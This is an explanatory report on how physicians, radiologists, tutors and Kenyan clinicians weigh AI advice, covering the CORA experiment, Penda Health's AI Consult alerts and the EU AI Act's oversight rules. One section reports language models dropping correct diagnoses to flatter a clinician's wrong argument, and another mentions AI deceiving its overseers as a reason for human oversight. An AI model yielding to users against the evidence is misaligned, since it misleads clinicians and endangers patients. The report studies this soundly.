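The researchers did not vary the citations, so they can't show that perceived support caused physicians to switch. Physicians rated the passages before giving their final answer but after seeing CORA's. Those who found CORA's answer convincing might have rated the passages more generously, despite instructions to judge them separately. The evidence about wrong answers is also limited, since physicians perceived support for only 23 of the wrong answers that contradicted a right one.

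### Whether the physician could be left out

The 87.5% does not mean that a clinic could replace its dermatologists with CORA. The questions came with the relevant facts written down and had one correct option, whereas in a clinic somebody has to examine the skin, ask about symptoms and decide which details matter. The researchers also used only questions for which CORA's search had found enough evidence, fewer than half of their collection. And the calculation counts all mistakes equally, although missing a melanoma is much worse than choosing the second-best cream for eczema.

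The derived figures show that the physicians' review did not make CORA's answers more accurate. It could have, because the physicians started with the right answer in 48 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong. A stronger model would leave them fewer errors to catch. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored 92.7% without searching any sources on the larger set of questions that the experiment drew from.

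Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI CONSILIUM*, describe another trial with similar results. In it, physicians who made patient-care decisions with GPT-4 scored higher than those with conventional resources, but had no clear advantage over GPT-4 alone.

### Radiologists and the ideal Bayesian reader

CORA gave physicians an answer to accept or reject. Many medical AI systems instead give a probability, and a physician can move their own estimate part of the way towards it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to estimate from chest X-rays the chance that patients had various conditions. Sometimes the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's predictions, or both. The AI was an image classifier, not a language model. The researchers judged accuracy against the average opinion of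 five experienced chest radiologists, because many of these conditions have no definitive test.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and its predictions moved their estimates closer to its own. Yet on average, the radiologists were no more accurate with the AI than without it. It improved their accuracy when it predicted with confidence that a condition was absent, but reduced their accuracy when its prediction was uncertain.

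To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal Bayesian reader. This is an imaginary radiologist who knows exactly how informative each piece of evidence is and combines the evidence according to the laws of probability. The calculation uses odds, so a 20% chance becomes odds of 1 to 4. It also uses a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the AI's prediction would be if the patient had the condition than if they did not. The researchers' model of a real radiologist adds a weight to each source:

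log odds with the AI = d × log odds without the AI + b × log likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction

An ideal reader gives both sources full weight, so b and d are both 1. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI (b) and 0.88 for their own reading (d). Agarwal and colleagues call this pattern automation neglect: giving the AI's evidence too little weight relative to one's own. They use "automation bias" only for cases where b is larger than d, which is narrower than the term's use in the flight experiments.

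Suppose, for example, that a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance that a patient has a condition. The AI has detected something the radiologist missed entirely, and its prediction is eight times as likely if the condition is present as if it is absent. An ideal reader would multiply the odds of 1 to 4 by 8, giving odds of 2 to 1, or a 67% chance. A radiologist with the estimated weights would reach only about 34%.

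Automation neglect can't explain why the AI sometimes did harm, because moving too little in the right direction still brings an estimate closer to the truth. The radiologists made a second mistake, which the researchers call signal dependence neglect. They treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray.

This can push an estimate the wrong way. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients and the AI puts a patient's risk at 30%. Taken alone, the AI's figure is a reason to raise one's estimate. But a radiologist who has already seen a suspicious shadow might expect a much higher figure if the patient had the condition, so 30% is a reason for that radiologist to be less sure. The researchers estimate that the AI's prediction created this conflict in 22.5% of assessments, and in these cases seeing the prediction made radiologists less accurate.

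Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should usually give an X-ray either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and only rarely to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. Hospitals would still need radiologists, who did better than the AI on cases where it was unsure. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the physician Eric Topol also argued for separate roles in a 2025 editorial published by the radiology society RSNA. In RSNA's press release (2025), Rajpurkar says radiologists are "stuck between distrust and dependence".

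### Experts and novices

Experts are more likely than novices to be right, so they have good reason to resist an AI more, but this becomes a problem when they reject correct advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more likely to follow wrong advice.

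Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, found the same pattern in education. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. GPT-4 gave its judgment in most tasks, and the researchers arranged for it to be right 80% of the time. They report that tutors under-relied on the AI more than the non-tutors did (19.5% compared with 13.1%) and over-relied on it less (66.0% compared with 74.4%). But these averages include tasks that people did without any AI, and separating those tasks shows more clearly how much the advice changed people's judgments.

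| Share of judgments that were wrong | Tutors, no AI | Tutors, with AI | Others, no AI | Others, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI's judgment was right | 25% | 18% | 22% | 11% |
| When the AI's judgment was wrong | 52% | 70% | 54% | 80% |

Wrong advice from the AI caused fewer errors among tutors than among the other participants, but right advice also prevented fewer. Expertise probably doesn't explain this, because the tutors were younger (22 years old on average, compared with 39) and were no more accurate without the AI (69.6% compared with 71.4%). Being a tutor may have made them more confident without making them better at the task, but the researchers did not measure confidence.

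Medical studies compare people with larger differences in experience. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* found that professors changed their diagnosis 65.8% of the time when an AI disagreed with it, compared with 84.0% for senior residents and 79.7% for junior residents. In the 26 cases where professors rejected the AI's diagnosis, their final diagnosis was right only 11 times. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a condition of the oesophagus, also found that non-experts corrected a mistake after correct AI advice more often than experts did, although the statistical evidence for a difference was fairly weak.

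Experience gives limited protection against wrong advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some of which came with a deliberately wrong suggestion from an AI. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

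Experts may also gain less from an AI because they make fewer mistakes for it to correct. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, language-model support raised the share of correct stroke-treatment decisions from 60% to 85% among non-specialists, while expert specialists, who started from a higher level, showed no statistically significant improvement. RAIR avoids this problem because it excludes cases the person already had right.

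The same difficulty affects comparisons between familiar and unfamiliar cases. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 written cases, read a recommendation from Google's Gemini 3 Flash and could then revise their plans. They left unchanged 22.1% of their plans for the kinds of cases they see in their own clinics, 13.5% for emergency and hospital cases, and 7.5% for specialist cases. The share of plans that followed clinical guidance rose from 50.5% to 70.0% overall, and from 30.2% to 60.4% for specialist cases.

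This fits the idea that physicians defer less on familiar cases, but their initial plans for clinic cases were also better and needed fewer changes. Some physicians may also have kept their plans because those plans already matched the AI's advice. Another Gemini model graded the plans against detailed guidance, and this grading may have rewarded physicians for adding every test the AI suggested. But physicians did sometimes reject bad advice. One refused to start a patient on a thyroid drug before a test had confirmed the diagnosis, while accepting other suggestions from the AI.

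### Evidence, confidence and beliefs about AI

These studies measured physicians' and tutors' decisions but not whether they thought an AI reasons, matches patterns or looks up answers, so they can't show whether these beliefs affect how experts respond to disagreement. They do suggest that it matters whether experts see evidence they can inspect and how confident they are in their own judgment.

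CORA provides the better evidence for the first. A physician's general view of AI probably changed little during a 20-to-30-minute session, yet physicians were more than twice as likely to adopt a correct answer when they saw support for it. A fixed belief about what language models are would not explain that difference, but it could explain why some physicians switched more than others overall.

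The evidence on confidence is less direct. Bergamaschi and colleagues did not ask their physicians how confident they were, though the physicians presumably felt surer about clinic cases than specialist ones. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment that measured people's beliefs and had them update their estimates after seeing an AI's recommendation. People gave the AI more weight when they believed it was accurate, and less when they were confident in their own first estimate. Colombatto and Fleming's experiments also suggested that expected accuracy matters.

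Beliefs about AI could still have contributed to the radiologists' mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether radiologists reasoned badly about the AI's predictions or reasoned well from a wrong idea of what those predictions meant. For example, radiologists who imagined that the AI could detect things in an X-ray that no human could would naturally treat its prediction as independent evidence. The researchers had told them how the AI worked and shown them fifty examples of its output. In a later survey, only 16% said it was inaccurate, so for most of them, a low opinion of the AI was not the reason they gave it too little weight.

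*Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* reports interviews with trainee general practitioners in Germany, which recorded their beliefs but not their decisions. Most trainees described language models as supportive tools and said that the physician remains responsible. One said they would never simply adopt a model's answer. Three recalled cases in which a model's output had almost strongly influenced them. A trainee who sees a model as only a tool may therefore still be open to persuasion. Feeling responsible for the decision may give someone more reason to check the evidence or more reason to trust their own judgment.

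### Models that give way to clinicians

CORA never saw the physicians' first answers, so it could not change its own to match. In an ordinary conversation, a physician may tell a chatbot what they think before asking for its opinion, or argue when it disagrees. If the model then abandons a correct answer to agree with the physician, it withdraws its objection before the physician has decided whether to heed it.

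Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, simulated such conversations with 21 versions of eight models, using 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. After a model chose a diagnosis, the researchers sent it a message in which a clinician argued for a different one, either the right diagnosis or a plausible wrong one.

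| Model | Gave up a right diagnosis after a wrong argument | Adopted the right diagnosis after a right argument |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 45.7% | 86.4% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 5.6% to 7.3% | 26.3% to 27.5% |

GPT-4o agreed with the clinician almost regardless of who was right. GPT-5 with extended reasoning rarely gave up a correct diagnosis, but it also rejected most good corrections. In effect, the model was now the judge and the clinician the advisor, with the same trade-off between accepting good advice and resisting bad advice.

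Whether clinicians give reasons also affects how often a model abandons a correct diagnosis, but the direction of the effect varies by model. GPT-5 without extended reasoning gave up a correct diagnosis 16.5% of the time when the clinician simply asserted a wrong one and 45.7% of the time when the clinician gave reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, giving way to 73.9% of assertions and 42.9% of arguments. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may treat an unexplained statement as an authoritative medical judgment, but they did not test this.

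This could reduce the benefit of a good advisor. GPT-5 without extended reasoning kept its correct diagnosis in 54.3% of these arguments. If physicians adopted 64.3% of the objections that remained, as they did with CORA, they would correct roughly 35% of their mistakes instead of 64.3%. The 54.3% and 64.3% figures come from different tasks, and the calculation applies only when a physician argues for a plausible wrong diagnosis before deciding. But an experiment in which the AI's answer stays fixed would not detect this loss.

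Sometimes a model doesn't contradict a clinician, even when the clinician is wrong. In another part of the research, models read a clinician's list of possible diagnoses before writing their own. When the clinician's list left out the right diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average than when they worked alone, and GPT-4o included it 29.8 points less often. The researchers had told the models to do their own analysis, so a physician could easily have mistaken the result for an independent second opinion.

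When Lopez and colleagues added a sentence in which the clinician admitted being unsure, the three models they tested it on recovered most or all of this loss. For models that readily agree with clinicians, they also recommend that clinicians ask for the AI's diagnosis before giving their own. Physicians can still write down their own answer first, as in the CORA experiment, as long as they don't show it to the model.

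## Red alerts in Kenyan clinics

The physicians who disagreed with CORA were answering written questions rather than treating patients. Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a language model to check clinicians' decisions during real visits. The tool, AI Consult, reads the clinician's notes and shows a red alert when it detects a serious problem. Physicians who reviewed 1,000 of these alerts thought the advice was nearly always sound, but found that clinicians had fully followed it only about a fifth of the time.

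Research at Penda has measured what clinicians did after an alert, but not what they believed about the model at the time. It still gives good evidence about practical reasons for ignoring a correct warning, which quiz experiments leave out. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree and diagnose and prescribe on their own. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, clinical officer Vyonne Njeri says her team may see five or six patients an hour, often without specialists to turn to.

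### Advice on request

The first version of AI Consult, which Penda introduced in February 2024, worked only on request. A clinician clicked a button in the patient's electronic record and chose a type of feedback, such as a short summary or a treatment plan, which OpenAI's GPT-4o then generated. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Some clinicians saved it for complex cases, so they got no second opinion when they were confident but wrong.

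Clinicians who asked for advice often didn't act on it. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 consultations in which a clinician had requested the tool's most detailed feedback. In 99% of them the advice fitted local guidelines, but in 62% the clinician changed nothing in response. Many had no need to, since the physicians saw no safety concern in 63% of the original notes. But in 362 consultations, clinicians continued with a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the model.

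Clinicians also seemed to follow bad advice more often than good advice, though this could reflect a reluctance to revise their plans. Of the model's 115 harmful recommendations, 67 (58%) appeared at least partly in the final notes. In 547 consultations, the notes originally contained a safety concern, and clinicians fully or partly fixed it in only 118 (22%) after seeing the advice. When Agweyu and colleagues audited the harmful recommendations that reviewers had classed as major, most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. Clinicians could "follow" such advice by leaving their notes alone, but they had to change their notes to follow good advice.

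### Traffic lights and alert fatigue

In January 2025, Penda replaced this version with one that runs without a request. Whenever a clinician completes and leaves an important part of the record (the patient's main complaint, the clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medication), GPT-4o checks the notes so far and returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore, and red as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can then keep the original decision or change it, and the model checks again after a change.

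The main risk with this design is alert fatigue, in which people receive so many warnings that they start dismissing even important ones. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, explain that Penda controlled the number of red alerts mainly by adding definitions and examples to the model's instructions. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, trigger a red alert because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Gaps in the patient's history also triggered red alerts at first, but Penda relaxed this rule because full compliance would have required too large a change in how clinicians worked. In effect, it gave up some reasonable red alerts so that clinicians would keep reading the others.

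Some early alerts were a nuisance. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) mentions alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take. In testing, acknowledging one red alert could also make the model check a section the clinician was still writing, which produced another.

Penda also had to decide when to run the model's checks. It first tried running them when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back could be uncomfortable. Penda therefore moved the checks earlier.

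### Fewer errors after coaching

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. The tool also ran silently for the other half, so researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of them without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After a first month for clinicians to get used to it, those with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14.

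The tool helped less in the first month. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the model's last check of at least one part of the notes was still red. It started at 35% to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts left problems unresolved nearly as often as those who couldn't. Penda responded by having respected colleagues and managers explain the tool and coach clinicians individually. It also showed clinicians how their left-in-red rates compared with their peers', which surprised many of them. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed around 40% among the rest. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4%, which could have been due to chance, to 13%.

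This is good evidence that clinicians can become much more responsive to a model's objections within weeks, but coaching may not explain all of the change. Penda had also made the tool faster and its alerts more reliable. Ranking clinicians by their red alerts gave them another reason to make the alerts disappear, which they could sometimes have done by writing fuller notes without treating the patient differently. The physicians' ratings suggest that care improved too, but those ratings were also based on the notes.

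Clinicians with the tool also began to avoid mistakes that it would have flagged. The share of their visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. Counting how often clinicians respond to alerts would miss this effect, because someone who has learned to record vital signs no longer gets the alert for leaving them out.

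Red alerts were worth reading but not always right. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the final treatment check was red, compared with 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. Clinicians who left an alert red may have been right in a substantial minority of cases. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly more often than chance on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and helped analyse it.

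Two patients died during the study, and Korom and colleagues judged both deaths potentially preventable with correct use of the tool. One patient, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate, saw a clinician in the group without the tool, so the alerts were hidden. The other, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, saw a clinician who had the tool. The model recommended oxygen and another check of the infant's breathing. The visit took place early in the first month, when red alerts did not always appear and Penda did not yet record whether clinicians acknowledged them. The clinician may have dismissed the alerts or never seen them. In a commentary, Javaid Iqbal Sofi writes that multiple red alerts were ignored in one case, but Korom and colleagues' paper does not establish this.

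### The trial of patient outcomes

In the 2025 study, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said eight days later that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. This difference could be due to chance. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), tested the tool's effect on patients in a trial with much more complete follow-up. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

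Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The two comparisons may point in opposite directions because patients were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the control group. If treatment fails more often at clinics like this one for reasons unrelated to the tool, the unadjusted figures would make the tool look worse than it is.

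Neither result shows a clear effect. The adjusted estimate is compatible with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate. One of them, Bilal Mateen, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

The trial therefore provides little evidence of whether clinicians heeded the model. Most primary care patients recover within two weeks, so ignoring a correct alert will rarely produce a recorded failure. Better evidence comes from the notes of 2,000 visits, which physicians reviewed. The odds that they found the treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high when the clinician had the tool, which suggests that clinicians acted on some of its advice.

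### The review of 1,000 red alerts

Agweyu and colleagues also asked a panel of six Kenyan family physicians to review 1,000 red alerts from the trial. The panel rated the model's output definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424, together 91.8%. It rated 40 outputs neutral and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The panel then judged how far the clinician had followed the advice and whether that decision was clinically justified.

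| Clinician's response | Alerts | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 | 214 |
| Total | 1,000 | 284 | 716 |

Of the 716 decisions that the panel thought unjustified, 701 involved following the advice only partly or not at all. So when the model objected, clinicians went wrong far more often by relying on it too little than by relying on it too much. But the review included only cases in which the model raised an alarm, which excluded any mistakes that clinicians overlooked because the model showed green. Those would be omission errors like the ones the students made in the flight simulator.

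Partial adherence is hard to interpret because one alert can contain several recommendations. OpenAI describes a patient with tonsillitis whose blood test also indicated anaemia. The model advised the clinician to reconsider the diagnosis, look for the cause, consider further tests and include anaemia in the treatment plan. The clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis, but the final notes list no new tests. OpenAI presents this as a success, but a reviewer could reasonably call it partial adherence.

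How often clinicians heeded good advice depends heavily on what counts as heeding. Of the 918 outputs that the panel considered safe and appropriate, clinicians followed 180 fully, 532 partly and 206 not at all. The rate is 20% if only full adherence counts and 78% if partial adherence counts too. CORA's physicians had a RAIR of 64%, but they were choosing between fixed answers, so they could not follow advice partly. The panel judged 85% of the partial responses unjustified, so it evidently thought clinicians had usually left out something important.

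Partial adherence may also explain why these results look worse than those of the 2025 study, in which only 20% of visits ended with a red alert. A clinician who follows some of an alert's recommendations may turn it yellow, and the 2025 study would have counted that alert as resolved. The trial also introduced no extra incentives to use the tool.

Clinicians showed some ability to recognise bad advice. They rejected 17 of the 42 outputs that the panel considered unsafe or inappropriate (40%), compared with 22% of the safe ones. But they also rejected 26% of the outputs with the highest rating, so doubts about quality can't fully explain the rejections.

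The panel's verdicts also have limits. Its members knew what the model had recommended and had endorsed the advice, so they may have been inclined to fault anyone who departed from it. They also worked from records, which might not show that a patient refused a test or had already left. A clinician whose notes matched the advice might have made the same change without the alert.

### What clinicians thought of the tool

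Most clinicians spoke well of AI Consult. Obong'o and colleagues gathered the views of 42 Penda staff on the first version. Twenty-five said they valued its responses. Seven said they were at first sceptical or afraid that it would replace them, but that these feelings faded with training, support from colleagues and improvements to the tool. In the 2025 study, 36 of the 57 clinicians who had the second version answered an anonymous survey, and all 36 said it improved the care they gave. One compared it to "a consultant in the room", while another warned that it "can mislead". Njeri likened it to a superior who tells you when you could do better.

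People who describe a tool this way seem closer to the reasoner view than the pattern-matcher view, but the researchers did not ask clinicians whether they thought the model could reason. Njeri also told NPR that the recommendations were helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. A clinician can therefore believe that an alert is correct but not useful for the patient they are seeing.

Clinicians' ratings were a poor guide to whether they acted on the tool's responses. They gave a thumbs-up to 99.5% of the responses they rated from the first version, but physicians who reviewed that version found that the clinicians usually changed nothing. Clinicians rated fewer than a third of the responses and may have skipped those they found useless. Some may also have hesitated to criticise a tool their employer was promoting.

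### Why correct warnings went unheeded

Several of the likely reasons have little to do with what clinicians thought a language model was. One is that the advice came too late. Even after Penda moved the checks earlier, some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had left to collect medicine, so the model flagged problems with decisions they had already carried out. Penda coached them to write during the visit.

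Workload probably mattered too. In the 2025 study, clinicians spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it, and the gap was largest in visits with many checks. At five or six patients an hour, the extra time would add more than a quarter of an hour of work to each hour. It would be understandable if clinicians did only the quickest part of what an alert recommended. In the later trial, consultations took a median of 11 minutes in both groups, which would fit this explanation, but the researchers did not test it.

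Some patients may have declined a recommended test because of its price, since patients paid cash in more than 40% of the visits in the 2025 study, but this explanation is untested. In the trial, clinicians tested only 5% to 6% of the patients they had classified as at risk of diabetes, with or without the tool. Clinicians without the tool can't have been rejecting its advice, so something else must have limited their testing, such as cost, habit or doubt that the test was needed.

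Patients' expectations may also discourage clinicians from following a correct alert. Korom and colleagues found that 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicine sought care elsewhere after the visit, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate medicine. The researchers suspect that patients judge a visit partly by whether they get the medicine they feel they need. A clinician who follows an alert and withholds an unnecessary antibiotic may therefore leave the patient dissatisfied.

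Clinicians sometimes had local knowledge that the model lacked. The first version suggested drugs that were not available in Kenya and classified a local cough syrup as an antibiotic. It also treated an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although oxygen levels tend to be lower at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. Clinicians were right to reject such advice. But the trial's panel of physicians, who had at least ten years of clinical experience in Kenya, approved of nearly all the alerts they saw, so such mistakes can't directly explain most of the unheeded alerts. The mistakes could have had an indirect effect if clinicians who had seen a few of them began to dismiss good advice too. Clinicians reported losing confidence in the first version when its responses did not fit local practice, much as the forecasters lost confidence in a model after seeing it err.

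General disbelief in language models has the least support of these explanations. Clinicians' opinions of the tool were mostly favourable, and they left far fewer alerts unresolved after a few weeks of coaching and technical fixes. OpenAI reports that clinicians often ignored red alerts at first because they did not know how important the alerts were. A manager can explain what a red alert means without changing anyone's view of whether a model thinks. Coaching may have changed deeper beliefs too, since Penda's clinical leaders discussed real cases in which following an alert had improved a patient's care.

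Some clinicians may still have distrusted the model. Those with the highest left-in-red rates improved at first but worsened again towards the end of the 2025 study, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they were disengaged. More than a third of the clinicians with the tool did not answer the survey, so the favourable results may not include the most sceptical. If clinicians used the pop-up to select their reason for keeping a decision, from options such as "patient already left", "patient cannot pay" and "advice is wrong", researchers could see how often disbelief was the reason.

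## Human oversight when the machine is right: the EU AI Act and tested remedies

Penda's clinicians could override any red alert, and the physicians who reviewed the alerts thought they did so too often. The European Union's AI Act will guarantee a similar power to people who oversee AI in areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices. The law mentions the risk of following a machine too readily, but not the risk of rejecting correct advice, which was the more common mistake in the reviewed alerts.

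Researchers have tested several ways to help people judge when to accept an AI's answer. Some have worked, at least in experiments, and none depends on what people think an AI is.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the Act covers systems that the law classifies as high-risk. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers (the companies that supply these systems) must enable human overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

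- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice when something goes wrong
- remain aware that people may rely on its output automatically or too much, which the law calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure

None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Lawmakers agreed to the delay partly because the technical standards that companies need to comply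 were late. Most systems already in use on those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, warns that a duty to make people aware of something may be hard to enforce. It also argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how many cases each overseer must handle in an hour. At Penda, workload and coaching probably affected how clinicians responded to alerts, and the employer controlled both.

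### A warning about only one of two errors

Article 14 mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance. It also protects the decision to overrule a system "in any particular situation", whether or not the overseer is right. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but nobody has to confirm a decision to ignore one. The confirmation requirement has some exceptions for policing and border control.

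Article 14 leaves room for concern about the other error, ignoring a system that is right. Overseers who understand a system's capacities as well as its limitations should know when it is likely to be right. The article also aims to reduce risks to health and safety, which can include ignoring a correct warning. But overseers would have to infer this concern from the text, whereas it mentions automation bias explicitly.

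One argument for this asymmetry is accountability, since people who must answer for a decision need the power to make it. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that people keep focusing on the human even when a machine makes the correction. In the study, 157 people planned a course schedule with a human adviser, who in some versions missed an invalid course choice. Participants trusted the adviser less after such an error. When an AI visibly caught it, they did not trust the AI any more than when there was nothing to correct. The study supports the accountability argument only indirectly, because every participant ended up with a valid schedule and the researchers measured trust rather than blame.

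Scale is another argument for human oversight. A caseworker who misreads a rule affects only their own cases, but a model that misreads it can repeat the mistake in every office that uses it. Overseers who can overrule the model may prevent this. They also need to be able to stop a system that seems to be right, because it might be deceiving them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, give the risk of deception as one reason to keep people involved even if AI becomes better at judging other AIs' work. They add that human values change, and that an AI may not be able to work out what people want in a completely new situation without asking them.

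Finally, overseers who wrongly overrule a machine can usually fall back on existing practice. If a doctor dismisses a correct diagnosis from an AI, the patient gets the care they would have received without the AI. The patient misses an improvement, whereas a doctor who follows a wrong diagnosis could cause a new harm.

This last argument is weaker than it looks. Existing practice also harms people, and a missed illness does a patient the same harm whether a doctor or a machine missed it. The fallback may also get worse over time if staff lose skills they no longer practise. And a law that warns only about relying too much on the machine could encourage overseers to reject its answers defensively, because they expect less criticism for doing so. Other rules, such as those on medical negligence, may discourage this, but Article 14 does not.

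The arguments for the asymmetry are good reasons to let people overrule a machine, but they don't justify leaving out the possibility that people will overrule it wrongly. Lawmakers could have kept every power in Article 14 and also required providers to make overseers aware that they might rely on a system too little, without obliging anyone to obey it.

### The neglected error and better models

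The omission matters more as models improve, because the model will be right in a growing share of disagreements. The invented example below covers 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. Working alone, the overseer is right 80% of the time. Their RAIR and RSR are both 0.6, so they decide wrongly in 40% of the disagreements where the model is right and 40% of those where they are. The example assumes that the overseer's mistakes are independent of the model's.

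| AI's accuracy | Only the AI right | Right AI answers rejected | Only the overseer right | Wrong AI answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 140 | 56 | 240 | 96 |
| 80% | 160 | 64 | 160 | 64 |
| 90% | 180 | 72 | 80 | 32 |
| 98% | 196 | 78 | 16 | 6 |

Over-reliance causes most of the avoidable mistakes when the AI is weakest. With the strongest AI, under-reliance causes about twelve times as many avoidable mistakes as over-reliance. The overseer is then right in about 91% of cases, although the AI alone would be right in 98%.

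People might also check a more accurate AI less carefully, as the students in the flight simulator seem to have done. But even accepting every wrong answer from the strongest AI would cause only 16 mistakes, compared with 78 from rejecting right answers. Over-reliance would still be the bigger problem if those few mistakes did much more harm, for example by sending an innocent person to prison. People and AI systems also tend to find the same cases difficult, so disagreements may be rarer in practice than in the table.

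*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished physics research problems, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less. One involved adapting a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run its own code, gave the right final answer to 49 of the 50.

At first Astra seemed to have done worse, because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong for differing from the experts' solutions. When they looked more closely and consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in those solutions. After the experts corrected the errors, Astra's answer was right in each of these cases.

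The researchers were in much the same position as an overseer whose own answer differs from a machine's. When the experts' solutions and Astra's answers disagreed, they checked both. If they had treated the experts' solutions as final, they would have rejected several right answers and left the experts' mistakes in place. They didn't need to decide whether Astra reasons or only predicts text, because they could test the calculation. Such testing is harder when a decision has no definite answer, as in hiring, or when an overseer has only a few minutes. Checking only disagreements also misses any mistake that the person and the AI have both made.

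The test doesn't show that people should always defer to such a model. Without web access, Astra wrongly rejected two of the problems as unsolvable, and a physicist who accepted either objection would have abandoned a problem that had an answer.

### Agreement between two AIs

People who can't check an answer themselves may look for a second opinion. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied this in a trivia tournament with 23 experienced quiz players in nine teams. In one part of the game, each team agreed on an answer, saw two AIs' answers, explanations and confidence levels, and then gave a final answer. Outside developers had built the tournament's 16 AIs from models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

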